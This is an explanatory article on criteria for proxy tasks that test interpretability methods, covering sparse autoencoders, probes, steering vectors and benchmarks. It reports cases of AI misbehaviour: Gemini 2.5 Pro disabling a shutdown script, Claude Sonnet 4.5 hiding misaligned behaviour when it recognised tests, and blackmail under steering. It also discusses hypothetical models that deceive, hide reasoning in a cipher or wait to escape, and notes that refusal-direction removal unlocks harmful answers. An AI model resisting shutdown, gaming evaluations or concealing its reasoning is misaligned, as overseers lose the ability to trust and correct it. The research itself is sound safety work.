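# Criteria for valid proxy tasks in evaluating interpretability methods

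## What a proxy task is and why interpretability research needs one

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what information a neural network holds at each step and how it gets from an input to an output. Engineers choose how a network learns but not what it learns, so even the people who built a model cannot simply look this up. A proxy task is a concrete problem with an objective score on which researchers try out an interpretability method because they cannot yet test the use they have in mind. For example, if the intended safety use is finding hidden goals in future AI systems, the proxy task could be to train a present-day model to pursue a secret goal and see whether the method helps other people find it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, set out the idea under this name.

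Researchers use proxy tasks because explanations of networks are hard to check and can be convincing even when they are wrong. A correct explanation can also be unimportant.

### Saliency maps and two worries

A saliency map marks the pixels on which an image classifier supposedly based its decision. For a photograph of a bird, it might highlight the beak, eye and outline, roughly where a person would look. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the classifier at all. They took Inception v3, a trained image classifier, and replaced its learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back until no learned weights remained. A map that describes the network should change substantially as the learned weights disappear. Two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, kept producing nearly the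 same map. Plain gradients (how much the output shifts when a pixel changes slightly) and GradCAM did change, so they passed the test.

Some other methods did worse on visual inspection than on numerical measures. With integrated gradients, the shape of the bird was still visible after several rounds of randomisation, although the pattern of positive and negative values had almost immediately stopped correlating with the original. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise their training images and did no better than chance on new ones. On these networks, Guided BackProp still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. An edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained network, gives strikingly similar pictures.

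The verdict on Guided BackProp is open to some doubt. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) treats the original test as confounded, and found that guided and plain backpropagation did equally well in a modified version of it on a set of custom tasks. Even if that verdict is wrong, a plausible picture is poor evidence that anyone has learned something about the network.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, uses the saliency maps to illustrate the worry that the field's insights may be illusory. He also worries that the insights may be unimportant. For example, someone might discover that a rounding quirk makes GPT-2 store the phrase "tough luck" as a vector 1.00001 times too long, which would be true but useless. Marks compares interpretability with neuroscience, which has produced plenty of sound findings but, as far as he knows, no truth drug that works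 better than alcohol.

Checks like the random-weights test protect against illusions that researchers already know about. Researchers tend to develop these checks after a new kind of claim has had time to mislead people. Marks therefore proposes that researchers use their insights to solve some problem, even a toy one, better than people can without interpretability. An illusory insight should fail when someone tries to use it, and an insight that solves a problem is less likely to be a mere curiosity.

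### The methods under test

Most of the interpretability methods discussed here work on language models. These models split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and pass them through a stack of layers to predict the next token. An *activation* is a list of numbers that the model computes while making this prediction. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and passes 2,304 numbers per token from each layer to the next.

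Reading these numbers one by one reveals little, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers look for *features* instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature as a geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. This structure is usually taken to be a direction, which is a fixed pattern across all 2,304 numbers. For example, if the refusal direction is removed from a chat model's activations, the model will answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

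A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small extra network used to find features without a predefined list of concepts. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. People or another language model then read the texts that activate an entry and guess what it represents. Researchers studying hallucinations with SAEs found entries that were active when a prompt named someone or something the model had learned facts about. Adjusting those entries could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said it didn't know.

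A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that takes a model's activations as input and detects a concept the researcher has already chosen. Trained on activations from a few thousand product reviews, labelled as praise or complaint, it learns to tell the two apart in new reviews. A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. Anthropic made one by comparing activations on prompts that amount to "you are in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. With the vector subtracted, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

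The *logit lens* takes the model's last step, which converts activations into scores for possible next words, and applies it to an earlier layer. On the prompt "The capital of France is", it might show "Paris" rising in the ranking some layers before the end. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that the logit lens captures only an activation's direct effect on the output and misses its effects through later layers.

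*Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer questions about activations in plain language. An *activation oracle* is typically a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. The researcher inserts activation vectors at reserved places in its prompt, next to a question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, and put the two words in both orders in case the oracle favoured the one it had read last. An oracle's answers can be fluent but uninformative. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

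All of these are *white-box* methods, which read or change a model's activations. A *black-box* method uses only inputs and outputs. Google DeepMind's team used one to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working through a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that the model was confused about which of two instructions took priority. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown did, the model always complied. The team no longer thinks that white-box methods are inherently more rigorous.

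A *model organism*, finally, is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have some known and usually undesirable property, like the secret goal in the opening example. Its attraction is that the evaluator knows the right answer in advance. (Sharkey and colleagues use the phrase in a sense closer to biology, for a standard specimen that everyone studies, the fruit fly of the field.)

### What a reconstruction score measures

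SAE research shows most clearly what goes wrong without proxy tasks. An SAE trains by minimising a quantity of this form:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

Here $x$ is the original activation, $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and $z$ lists how strongly each dictionary entry is active. The left-hand term penalises reconstruction error, the right-hand term penalises using many entries, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Researchers then judged designs by much the same trade-off, counting a new SAE as an improvement if it had a lower error with the same number of active entries.

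Researchers commonly report the error in two ways. *Explained variance* is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. It is 0 for a reconstruction no better than the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy. *Loss recovered* is based on how much the model's predictions worsen when the reconstruction replaces the original activation in the running model. If the model's prediction loss is normally 2, rises to 12 when zeros replace the activations, and is 3 with the reconstruction, the SAE has recovered nine tenths of the loss.

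A figure of 90 per cent is hard to interpret, because the missing tenth might be noise or might contain the concept an auditor is looking for. A concept that rarely comes up contributes little to an average. A small error can also mean a large loss of ability. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million dictionary entries into GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

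Even the part of an activation that an SAE reconstructs may be built from the wrong features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they knew what a perfect SAE would find. They gave four SAE designs the right dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were common and many rare, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. In an easier version where all features were equally common, TopK recovered almost all of them, while another design, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining about 67% of the variance. Explained variance therefore did not distinguish a nearly useless dictionary from a good one.

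Artificial data may differ from real activations in ways that matter, so Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models. They kept parts of each SAE at or near random values and trained only the rest. These partly random SAEs scored 0.79 on explained variance, compared with 0.85 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87, compared with 0.90, on a measure of how accurately written descriptions of an SAE's entries predict when those entries are active.

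Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, came even closer to the saliency-map check by randomising the language model itself. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings the reconstruction and description scores were similar, so these usual scores mostly failed to capture a real difference in what the SAEs found. On random networks the SAEs' entries tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while on trained networks the entries became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

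Papers on SAEs often call these scores "proxy metrics", which are easy to confuse with proxy tasks, but the scores stand in for the quality of an SAE and not for a safety use. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes how, when such a metric is noisy, researchers justify each new design with a small gain, build later work on the winner, and put effort into changes that only look like improvements. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, found that one family, Matryoshka SAEs, was far better at separating concepts from one another despite slightly worse reconstruction. Researchers have partly taken this problem into account. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) still reports explained variance and loss recovered, but it also reports scores on well over a hundred classification tasks.

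### Google DeepMind's change of course

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping for a way to turn any activation into something readable. The team showed that the technique scaled to frontier models and found designs with lower error. But it did not know how low the error needed to be, or what the error implied about what SAEs could do. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's new approach, Nanda called the metrics "pretty mediocre" and said he did not think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

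The team learned more once it asked what SAEs were good for. SAEs were useful for suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but simpler tools such as probes worked better when the researcher already knew which concept to look for. The team therefore moved effort away from SAEs. It doubts it could have made that decision confidently from reconstruction scores.

SAEs were only part of the reason for the wider change. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer networks almost completely and was disappointed by its own and others' progress. Meanwhile, the models had become more interesting to study. For instance, they now recognised when they were being tested, which earlier models hardly did, and researchers had better ways of building model organisms.

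In the new approach, a project starts from a "North Star", the team's name for a safety use, and tracks progress towards it with a proxy task, "an objective task that gives empirical feedback". In the team's worked example, the North Star is to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the proxy task is to suppress this behaviour in a current model that shows it. This proxy is imperfect because an intervention may change the model's behaviour through a side effect without changing its awareness of the test. The team judges a proxy task by asking whether success on it would make them believe they had got closer to the North Star. They think reducing an SAE's error fails this criterion because they see no clear North Star to which it corresponds.

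The North Star also separates this proposal from Marks's. Solving a task is evidence that an insight is true, which addresses his worry about illusions. The team ties the task to a safety use because a true insight may still be unimportant.

Both proposals exclude goals that only make sense within interpretability. The standard example is "find the circuit for X", where a circuit is a set of connected components that together produce some behaviour. By definition, only interpretability methods can do this, so there are no other kinds of method to compare them with, and judging the result usually requires more interpretability. In contrast, any method can be used to "make this model more honest", and the result can be seen in the model's behaviour. Google DeepMind's team applies the same rule to smaller findings, and regards "this SAE entry has a causal effect and seems to represent awareness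 of being tested" as weaker evidence than "steering with a vector made from test-related prompts increases blackmail".

A proxy task can still test understanding. A researcher who thinks they know why a model deceives can predict which small change to the prompt will stop it, and then try the change. Researchers dispute whether tasks are the right measure of understanding at all. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), for example, argues that success on a proxy is informative only if the method has found structure that matters beyond the proxy.

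The team warns against optimising too hard for any one task. A lie detector that reacts only when a model openly tells itself to lie could score perfectly on a benchmark made of such cases and still miss every strategic deception.

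## Five criteria for a good proxy task

The five criteria come from arguments by Marks, Google DeepMind's team, and other critics of the field. Neither Marks nor the DeepMind team gives a complete list.

| Criterion | What it requires | Failure it guards against | Short test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known ground truth | The evaluator knows the right answer independently of the method | A plausible wrong answer passes as a discovery | Could the evaluator seal the answer in an envelope before anyone runs the method? |
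| Resistance to plain supervised learning | Something stops people from solving the task by collecting labelled examples and training on them | An elaborate method gets credit for what ordinary training does better | What exactly prevents someone from collecting the ideal training set? |
| Safety relevance | Success bears on a named safety use | A finding is true but useless for safety | Would success change your belief about progress on the safety use? |
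| Realism | Models, behaviours and data resemble those of the safety use | The method depends on some convenience of the set-up | Which conveniences will be missing in the real case? |
| Sensitivity to genuine understanding | Methods that reveal something true about the model pass much more often than methods that do not | A shortcut earns the same score as an insight | What is the cheapest way to pass while knowing nothing about the model's workings? |

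### Known ground truth

Marks compares jailbreaking a model with extracting a secret it is unwilling to reveal. In a jailbreak, a user tricks the model into doing something it would normally refuse to do, such as giving instructions for a bomb, and it is usually easy to see whether the trick worked. An auditor trying to extract a secret may get a "false confession", a supposed secret that the model does not believe, and may have no independent way to check it. If colleagues planted the secret, they can compare it with the confession.

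Neuroscientists have the same difficulty, and some have proposed testing their methods on a microprocessor, a complicated system whose design is fully known.

A model's behaviour is easier to verify than its mechanism. Someone who trains a model to put chocolate in every recipe can check that it does, but will find it harder to check how the network produces this behaviour. Barez and colleagues list it as an open question whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth.

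An experiment can sometimes replace an answer that is known in advance and kept hidden. Researchers didn't need to know beforehand what removing the refusal direction would do, as long as the experiment could have had the opposite result.

### Resistance to plain supervised learning

This criterion comes from Marks's argument about where interpretability could be worth using. He assumes that people want a model to behave well and do not intrinsically care how the network does it. He illustrates this with a choice, which he thinks comes from Yann LeCun, between an AI doctor whose diagnoses are right 99% of the time and a fully interpretable one whose diagnoses are right 95% of the time. Most people would pick the more accurate doctor.

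Machine learning can already produce good behaviour, given inputs and a way to judge what the model does with them, such as correct labels for photographs of cats and dogs or a grader who rewards good answers. Training adjusts the network until its behaviour scores well. Marks calls the judging step *behavioural oversight* because it depends only on the model's inputs and outputs.

If people can easily provoke and recognise a problem, they can collect examples and train it away. This works very well, so an interpretability method is unlikely to do better. For example, some researchers build a steering vector against sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, from conversations that do and do not display it, but anyone who has those conversations could also train on them. Marks expects that most attempts to use interpretability to build accurate classifiers or make models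 harder to jailbreak won't do better than training either.

Interpretability should therefore have its best chance where the recipe lacks something it needs that ordinary effort won't supply. Marks identifies two such structural obstacles, one involving oversight and one involving data.

People cannot oversee a model properly when they do not know enough to judge the behaviour they see. For example, reviewers would reward code that passes its tests through a trick too subtle for them to notice. Marks also invents a chatbot that praises a user's pun about atoms while writing in its private reasoning, in a simple letter-substitution cipher, that the joke is tired and overused. A reader who cannot decode the reasoning sees nothing wrong with the reply. Interpretability is useful here only if the model has the knowledge that reviewers lack and that knowledge is hard to get by asking.

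An obstruction to data means that people cannot collect the examples that would separate good behaviour from bad. Marks gives the example of a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In its training data, all the X-rays showing pneumonia come from hospital A and all the others from hospital B, so the classifier can get every example right by learning to tell the hospitals apart. More careful labelling would not help, because the labels are already correct. X-rays of pneumonia patients at B and of other patients at A would help, but getting them might involve moving sick people between hospitals. Marks's experiment with professional biographies has the same structure, because gender predicts profession perfectly in the data.

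He gives two more worrying versions. A model might behave well until it is certain it has a real opportunity to escape, and every fake opportunity its developers construct might contain some sign that it is fake. Or a model might report what its users believe instead of what it believes. Developers can find questions on which these beliefs would differ, but if they do not know the answers, they cannot tell which belief the model is reporting.

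It is debatable how often such obstructions are structural. Marks advises people outside research to try for better data or oversight first, since that is often simpler. A sceptic can add that anyone prepared to put a lot of effort into interpretability could put it into creating the missing data instead. This seems right for the X-rays, where enough money would solve the problem. It is less convincing for the model that is waiting to escape, because creating the missing example would mean giving the model a real chance to do serious harm.

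Researchers also disagree somewhat about which uses matter most. Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems that nobody anticipated, and more to overseeing a model's thinking when the data needed to isolate that thinking is missing. Google DeepMind's team found SAEs useful mainly for discovery. Supervised learning is hard to apply to discovery too, since nobody can label examples of a problem they have not thought of.

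### Safety relevance

In *Downstream Applications as Validation of Interpretability*, Marks (2025) sets a rule against goals that refer to interpretability. He recalls illustrating it in a 2024 talk with made-up conversations between Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the head of AT&T. In one, Shannon justifies information theory by its applications within information theory. Marks thinks this is like justifying interpretability research by what it reveals about neural mechanisms. He would prefer Shannon to name a problem that nobody else can solve, however small.

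Making a model better at chess would satisfy Marks's rule, but probably not Google DeepMind's stricter demand for a link to a safety use.

A proxy task can also be relevant to safety because of the subject it studies. In one project that the team supervised, researchers compared a *reasoning model*, which writes out long chains of thought, with the base model it was trained from. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, for instance those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks from an earlier step. The researchers suspected that the base model could already backtrack, but not reliably at the right moments. They built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack, and it recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The hybrid itself isn't needed for safety, but the team accepts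 the task because it tests an explanation of how reasoning training works, which the team considers important enough on its own.

### Realism

A task can be unrealistic because of its model, its data or how the behaviour arose. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out that many studies examine how a language model predicts a single next token, whereas people use these models to write long passages. They value such simplified settings as controlled testbeds but warn that the findings may not transfer.

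Google DeepMind's team is wary of starting open-ended research on toy models, very small language models such as GPT-2 Small, or model organisms. It worries that researchers will study quirks that appear nowhere else. It does not rule such projects out, but it expects a more convincing safety use and proxy task from them than from a project on a frontier model.

Marks is more lenient. He thinks a toy problem can provide most of the evidence that an insight is real. He also thinks arguments about future AI systems can partly settle the separate question of whether similar problems will arise in practice.

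### Sensitivity to genuine understanding

A reasonable-looking score can miss important differences, as Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows. Several of the steering vectors the researchers tried completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not cause it to blackmail anyone, while others did cause blackmail. A task scored by counting mentions of tests would have rated all of these vectors equally successful.

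Rewarding whichever vector produced the most blackmail would also have been a poor solution, because a vector might increase blackmail for an unrelated reason. The result is informative only if researchers did not aim for it. Jack Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic team, finds objective tasks useful for checking a finding at the end of the research but less helpful during it.

Requiring a precise effect can make a task more sensitive. Suppose someone claims to have found the part of a language model that compares items when it sorts a list. Orgad and colleagues suggest changing that part so that two chosen items swap places in the output. Almost any damage to a network can make its sorting worse, but damage would rarely swap exactly those two items.

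Another way is to measure what people learn. Barez and colleagues propose asking people to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, with and without an explanation of its workings, and taking the difference:

$$U = P(\text{correct prediction}\mid\text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction}\mid\text{no explanation})$$

If people predict correctly 70% of the time with the explanation and 55% without it (invented figures), then $U$ is 0.15. Studies of this kind are expensive, and an explanation that helps an interpretability researcher may mean nothing to a doctor. They also don't show whether people could have learned as much by questioning the model.

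### How far success should change a belief

Google DeepMind's question has a natural expression in Bayes' rule. Let $R$ mean that a method gives real insight into a model, and $S$ that it succeeds on the task. Then

$$P(R\mid S)=\frac{P(S\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(S\mid R)\,P(R)+P(S\mid \text{not }R)\,P(\text{not }R)}$$

In a hypothetical example, a researcher thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a new method gives real insight. The method would pass a weak task with probability 0.6 if it gives real insight and 0.3 if it does not. A strict task is harder to pass in both cases, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.05.

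| | Weak task | Strict task |
|---|---|---|
| Real insight, and passes | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |
| No real insight, but passes | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 |
| Belief after a pass | 0.18 / 0.39 ≈ 0.46 | 0.12 / 0.155 ≈ 0.77 |
| Belief after a failure | 0.12 / 0.61 ≈ 0.20 | 0.18 / 0.845 ≈ 0.21 |

After a pass on the weak task, the researcher should still think it slightly more likely than not that the method gives no real insight. A pass is stronger evidence when the ratio between the pass rates of methods with and without real insight is higher, and this ratio is 2 for the weak task and 8 for the strict one. The strict task is therefore better, even though a method with real insight fails it more often than not, and a failure on it is far from conclusive for that reason.

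Passing three weak tasks provides as much evidence as passing the strict one (2 × 2 × 2 = 8) only if the tasks are independent, meaning that a method that gives no insight is no more likely to pass one task if it has passed another. Often the tasks aren't independent, because the same shortcut works on all three.

### Earlier demands and the actionability proposal

Researchers asked for tests like these well before anyone called them proxy tasks. Orgad and colleagues trace this concern to Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who argued in 2017 that without clear criteria the field might favour intuitively appealing methods over useful ones.

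Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, took up the complaint in a series of essays in 2023. He looked at the four papers with "interpretability" in their titles at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI conference, and judged that none tested its method in a way an engineer would find compelling. He thought it was inadequate to judge results by intuition, or by a metric that measures nothing of practical value. He wanted tasks in which an interpretation helps someone predict how a network will handle unusual inputs, edit the network, or replace it with something simpler. Casper told the podcast AXRP (2023) that engineering applications also give a good signal of whether the field is making progress. He did not oppose basic research, but thought it received most of the effort.

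Orgad and colleagues propose something broader than a proxy task. They want the field to judge interpretability work by its *actionability*, the extent to which it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in service of a goal outside interpretability. They grade this on two scales. *Concreteness* is how precisely the researchers specify the action. "Could inform safety research" scores low, and exact instructions for implementing a change score high. *Validation* is how much evidence there is that the action works.

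Early research on circuits scores low on both concreteness and validation, but Orgad and colleagues do not see this as a reason to stop it. Some proposals for making training or deployment more efficient are concrete but untested. Methods for editing facts stored in a model score high on both scales, as does Anthropic's use of internal activations in a safety audit of Claude. Using a proxy task mainly raises the validation score, because researchers must carry out the proposed action and measure the result.

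The proposal by Orgad and colleagues differs from the five criteria on safety relevance because it counts improvements in performance as well as in safety. One of their examples is a study that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. They acknowledge that some researchers accept only safety as a goal and regard better performance as a dual-use problem.

David Bau, who studies the internals of neural networks, has defended curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues say they do not disagree, because they want to track actionability without demanding it of every project. In a similar exchange over Marks's proposal, one reader argued that information theory's elegance was the best sign that it would be widely useful. Marks replied that many elegant mathematical structures have no use, and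 that a framework with no applications after a reasonable time should get little credit for elegance.

### Where the criteria conflict

The sharpest conflict is between ground truth and realism. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that testing such a detector requires examples that can be confidently labelled as deceptive or honest, and that researchers currently lack them. Suppose a coding model falsely reports that it ran some tests. It may be lying, or it may have lost track of what it did. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by training a model to lie on cue, but a detector that catches this model may not catch one that deceives without being trained to. Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds valuable but insufficient on their own. Google DeepMind's team thinks it would be reasonable to put off studying lie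 detection until better natural examples turn up.

The Bayes example can be extended to include whether insight into the test model carries over to the safety use. Suppose the strict task uses a small model with a planted behaviour, and real insight into that model carries over half of the time. The weak task uses a natural behaviour in a deployed model, and insight from it carries over nine times out of ten. Multiplying these figures, which are also invented, by 0.77 and 0.46 respectively gives about 0.4 for both tasks. The stricter task has no overall advantage because its lower chance of carrying over offsets the greater certainty it gives about the test model. It therefore makes sense to use both kinds of task, particularly since a shortcut that works on a planted behaviour may not work on a natural one.

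Ground truth also conflicts with resistance to supervised learning, because if the evaluator has the right answers, someone could train on them. Designers get around this by withholding the answers, as they do when people search a model for a planted goal. The task is then hard partly because of this restriction, which makes sense only if people will lack similar information when they use the method for safety.

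A realistic task can be too easy to solve with ordinary methods. Gemini's resistance to shutdown was a natural behaviour in a frontier model, and reading the model's reasoning was enough to explain it. Ordinary methods work least well on problems that a model conceals, but researchers can seldom be sure they have found a natural case of concealment, so they usually have to plant one.

A safety-relevant task is not necessarily a good test of understanding, either. Anthropic's steering of Sonnet 4.5 was about as relevant and realistic as a task can be, but the best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

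Whether a criterion is strictly necessary depends on what success is meant to show. Someone who claims that interpretability is worth using in practice needs a task that ordinary training cannot solve just as well. Someone who only claims to understand how a model refuses requests does not need such a task, and can test the claim by removing the refusal direction even though there are easier ways to jailbreak a model. Safety relevance is essential to Google DeepMind's purpose but not to Marks's, and realism is a matter of degree for both. Ground truth is necessary only in the sense that something must be able to prove the method wrong. It can be the result of an experiment and need not be known in advance. Sensitivity is the hardest criterion to give up for anyone who wants evidence of understanding, because if methods with and without insight pass equally often, the ratio in Bayes' rule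 is 1 and a pass leaves the researcher's belief at 0.3.

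## Classifying known concepts, and how to choose a fair baseline

Classifying texts by whether they contain a concept is among the simplest proxy tasks. Researchers pick a concept, such as a user's intention to do harm, collect labelled texts with and without it, and measure how well a method separates new ones. The score is objective, but anyone who has the labelled texts can also train an ordinary classifier on them. Marks expects interpretability to be of little use in that situation. Three studies in 2025 tested SAEs on this task, and simpler methods outperformed them in all three.

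### How an SAE probe works

An ordinary linear probe uses every number in an activation, multiplying each by a learned weight and adding up the results. An SAE probe is also linear, but it uses only a few of the SAE's dictionary entries. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a language model on each training text and kept the activation at the last token. The SAE turned this into a list $z$ of how active each entry was, between about 16,000 and a million numbers long and nearly all zeros. For each entry $i$ they then computed

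$$d_i=\left|m_i^{+}-m_i^{-}\right|$$

where $m_i^{+}$ is the entry's average activity over the training texts with the concept and $m_i^{-}$ is its average over those without it. They kept the $k$ entries with the largest differences, usually 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) on those alone.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, hoped that such a probe would cope better with unfamiliar data, and explained why in a 2025 post. A probe can learn noise, which holds only for the training examples; spurious correlations, which hold for all data collected in the same way but fail elsewhere; or the true signal. Any decent probe ignores noise if it has enough data, so the interesting difference is in how probes handle spurious correlations. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts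 such as danger and violence, and that the SAE had entries for them. A probe limited to a few entries would then have to use those, whereas an ordinary probe could add up thousands of weak clues about style and formatting.

### Detecting harmful intent

The team chose harmful intent because other people cared about detecting it and SAEs seemed to have a chance of doing so. The harmful requests in the training data came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, both public collections. The team put some harmful requests inside jailbreaks and some alarming text inside innocent instructions, such as a request only to count the words. The label depended on what the user wanted, so a jailbroken request still counted as harmful if the model complied.

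There were 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. Another 3,850 examples tested generalisation. They came from other collections and used other tricks, such as asking for the text in capitals instead of a word count. The team measured performance by AUROC (also called AUC), the chance that a probe scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

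An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. The best single SAE entry could not fit the training data. With about 20 entries, SAE probes did almost perfectly on familiar data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar data, the reverse of what the team had predicted. The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too few conversations, but training them further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

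The team also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, with no limit on the number of entries. On familiar test data, these probes scored 0.0018 lower than probes on the original activations. On unfamiliar data, they scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with an SAE that had received the extra chat training. The SAE therefore discarded information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar data.

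The result may be slightly unfair to SAEs. While inspecting SAE entries, the team noticed one that responded to question marks, and found that only the harmless collection contained questions. It removed this and other formatting differences before training the probes. Without the SAE's help, the linear probe would presumably have learned the same false clues. The team had said that it would be encouraged if SAEs merely came close to the baseline in a different way, but because the baseline scored 0.999, the experiment could hardly have shown that SAEs were better.

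### A search for harder conditions

Kantamneni and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the DeepMind study, looked for conditions in which SAEs might have an advantage. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. In separate experiments, they cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the labels at random. For eight tasks, they tested on a different kind of text than they trained on, such as a translation.

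Anyone who tries many SAE probes and reports the best test score will find some wins by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who has five ordinary methods, picks the one that does best on validation data, and applies it to the test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes added to the options. SAEs pass this "quiver of arrows" test if adding them raises the practitioner's test scores.

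With plenty of clean data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option made average performance slightly worse. With scarce or unbalanced data, the option made no meaningful difference. Validation data is misleading when labels are noisy or the texts change, so in those cases the study compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe had no meaningful advantage with noisy labels and often did worse when the texts changed.

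In one of those failures, an SAE entry described as "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing that phrase with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations its AUC fell to 0.64 because the entry was not active on the French phrase at all, which a reader would not have guessed from the description.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes. They had used each entry's highest activity anywhere in the prompt, where Kantamneni and colleagues looked only at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic approach on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still saw only the last token. They therefore added a probe that could also use the whole prompt:

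$$\sum_t \operatorname{softmax}_t(x_t\cdot q)\,(x_t\cdot v)$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The learned vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ picks out the concept. With this baseline available, the SAEs' share of wins fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels, who had wanted SAEs to win, describe how they repeatedly believed promising SAE results, but the improvement disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

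### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering, and included prompting and fine-tuning among the methods it compared. It sampled 500 concepts for each task from descriptions of SAE entries and used 144 training examples per concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the half that contained the concept, and the model under study wrote the other half. The detection test also included deliberately confusing texts that used a related word in a different sense.

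Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detecting a concept, and SAEs were not competitive. Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation of examples without the concept from the average of those with it, then scores a new text by how far its activations lie along the resulting direction.

In the steering test, the model followed ordinary instructions while each method tried to make it bring in the concept. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

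$$\frac{3}{1/c+1/i+1/f}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. A method therefore gets no credit for making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" incoherently. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than difference-in-means here too. Among the methods that work on activations, only ReFT-r1 came close to prompting and fine-tuning. It learns a direction from the labelled examples, and Wu and colleagues designed it themselves.

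However, the SAEs had less information than most of their rivals, which learned from the 144 examples. The SAEs depended on an automatically written description of each entry, which could be wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced these descriptions with labels from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each entry's activity predicted each tag, discarded entries that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose the steering strength separately for each match. SAE steering then came close to the score that AxBench reports for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of extra weights, but it still did not match prompting.

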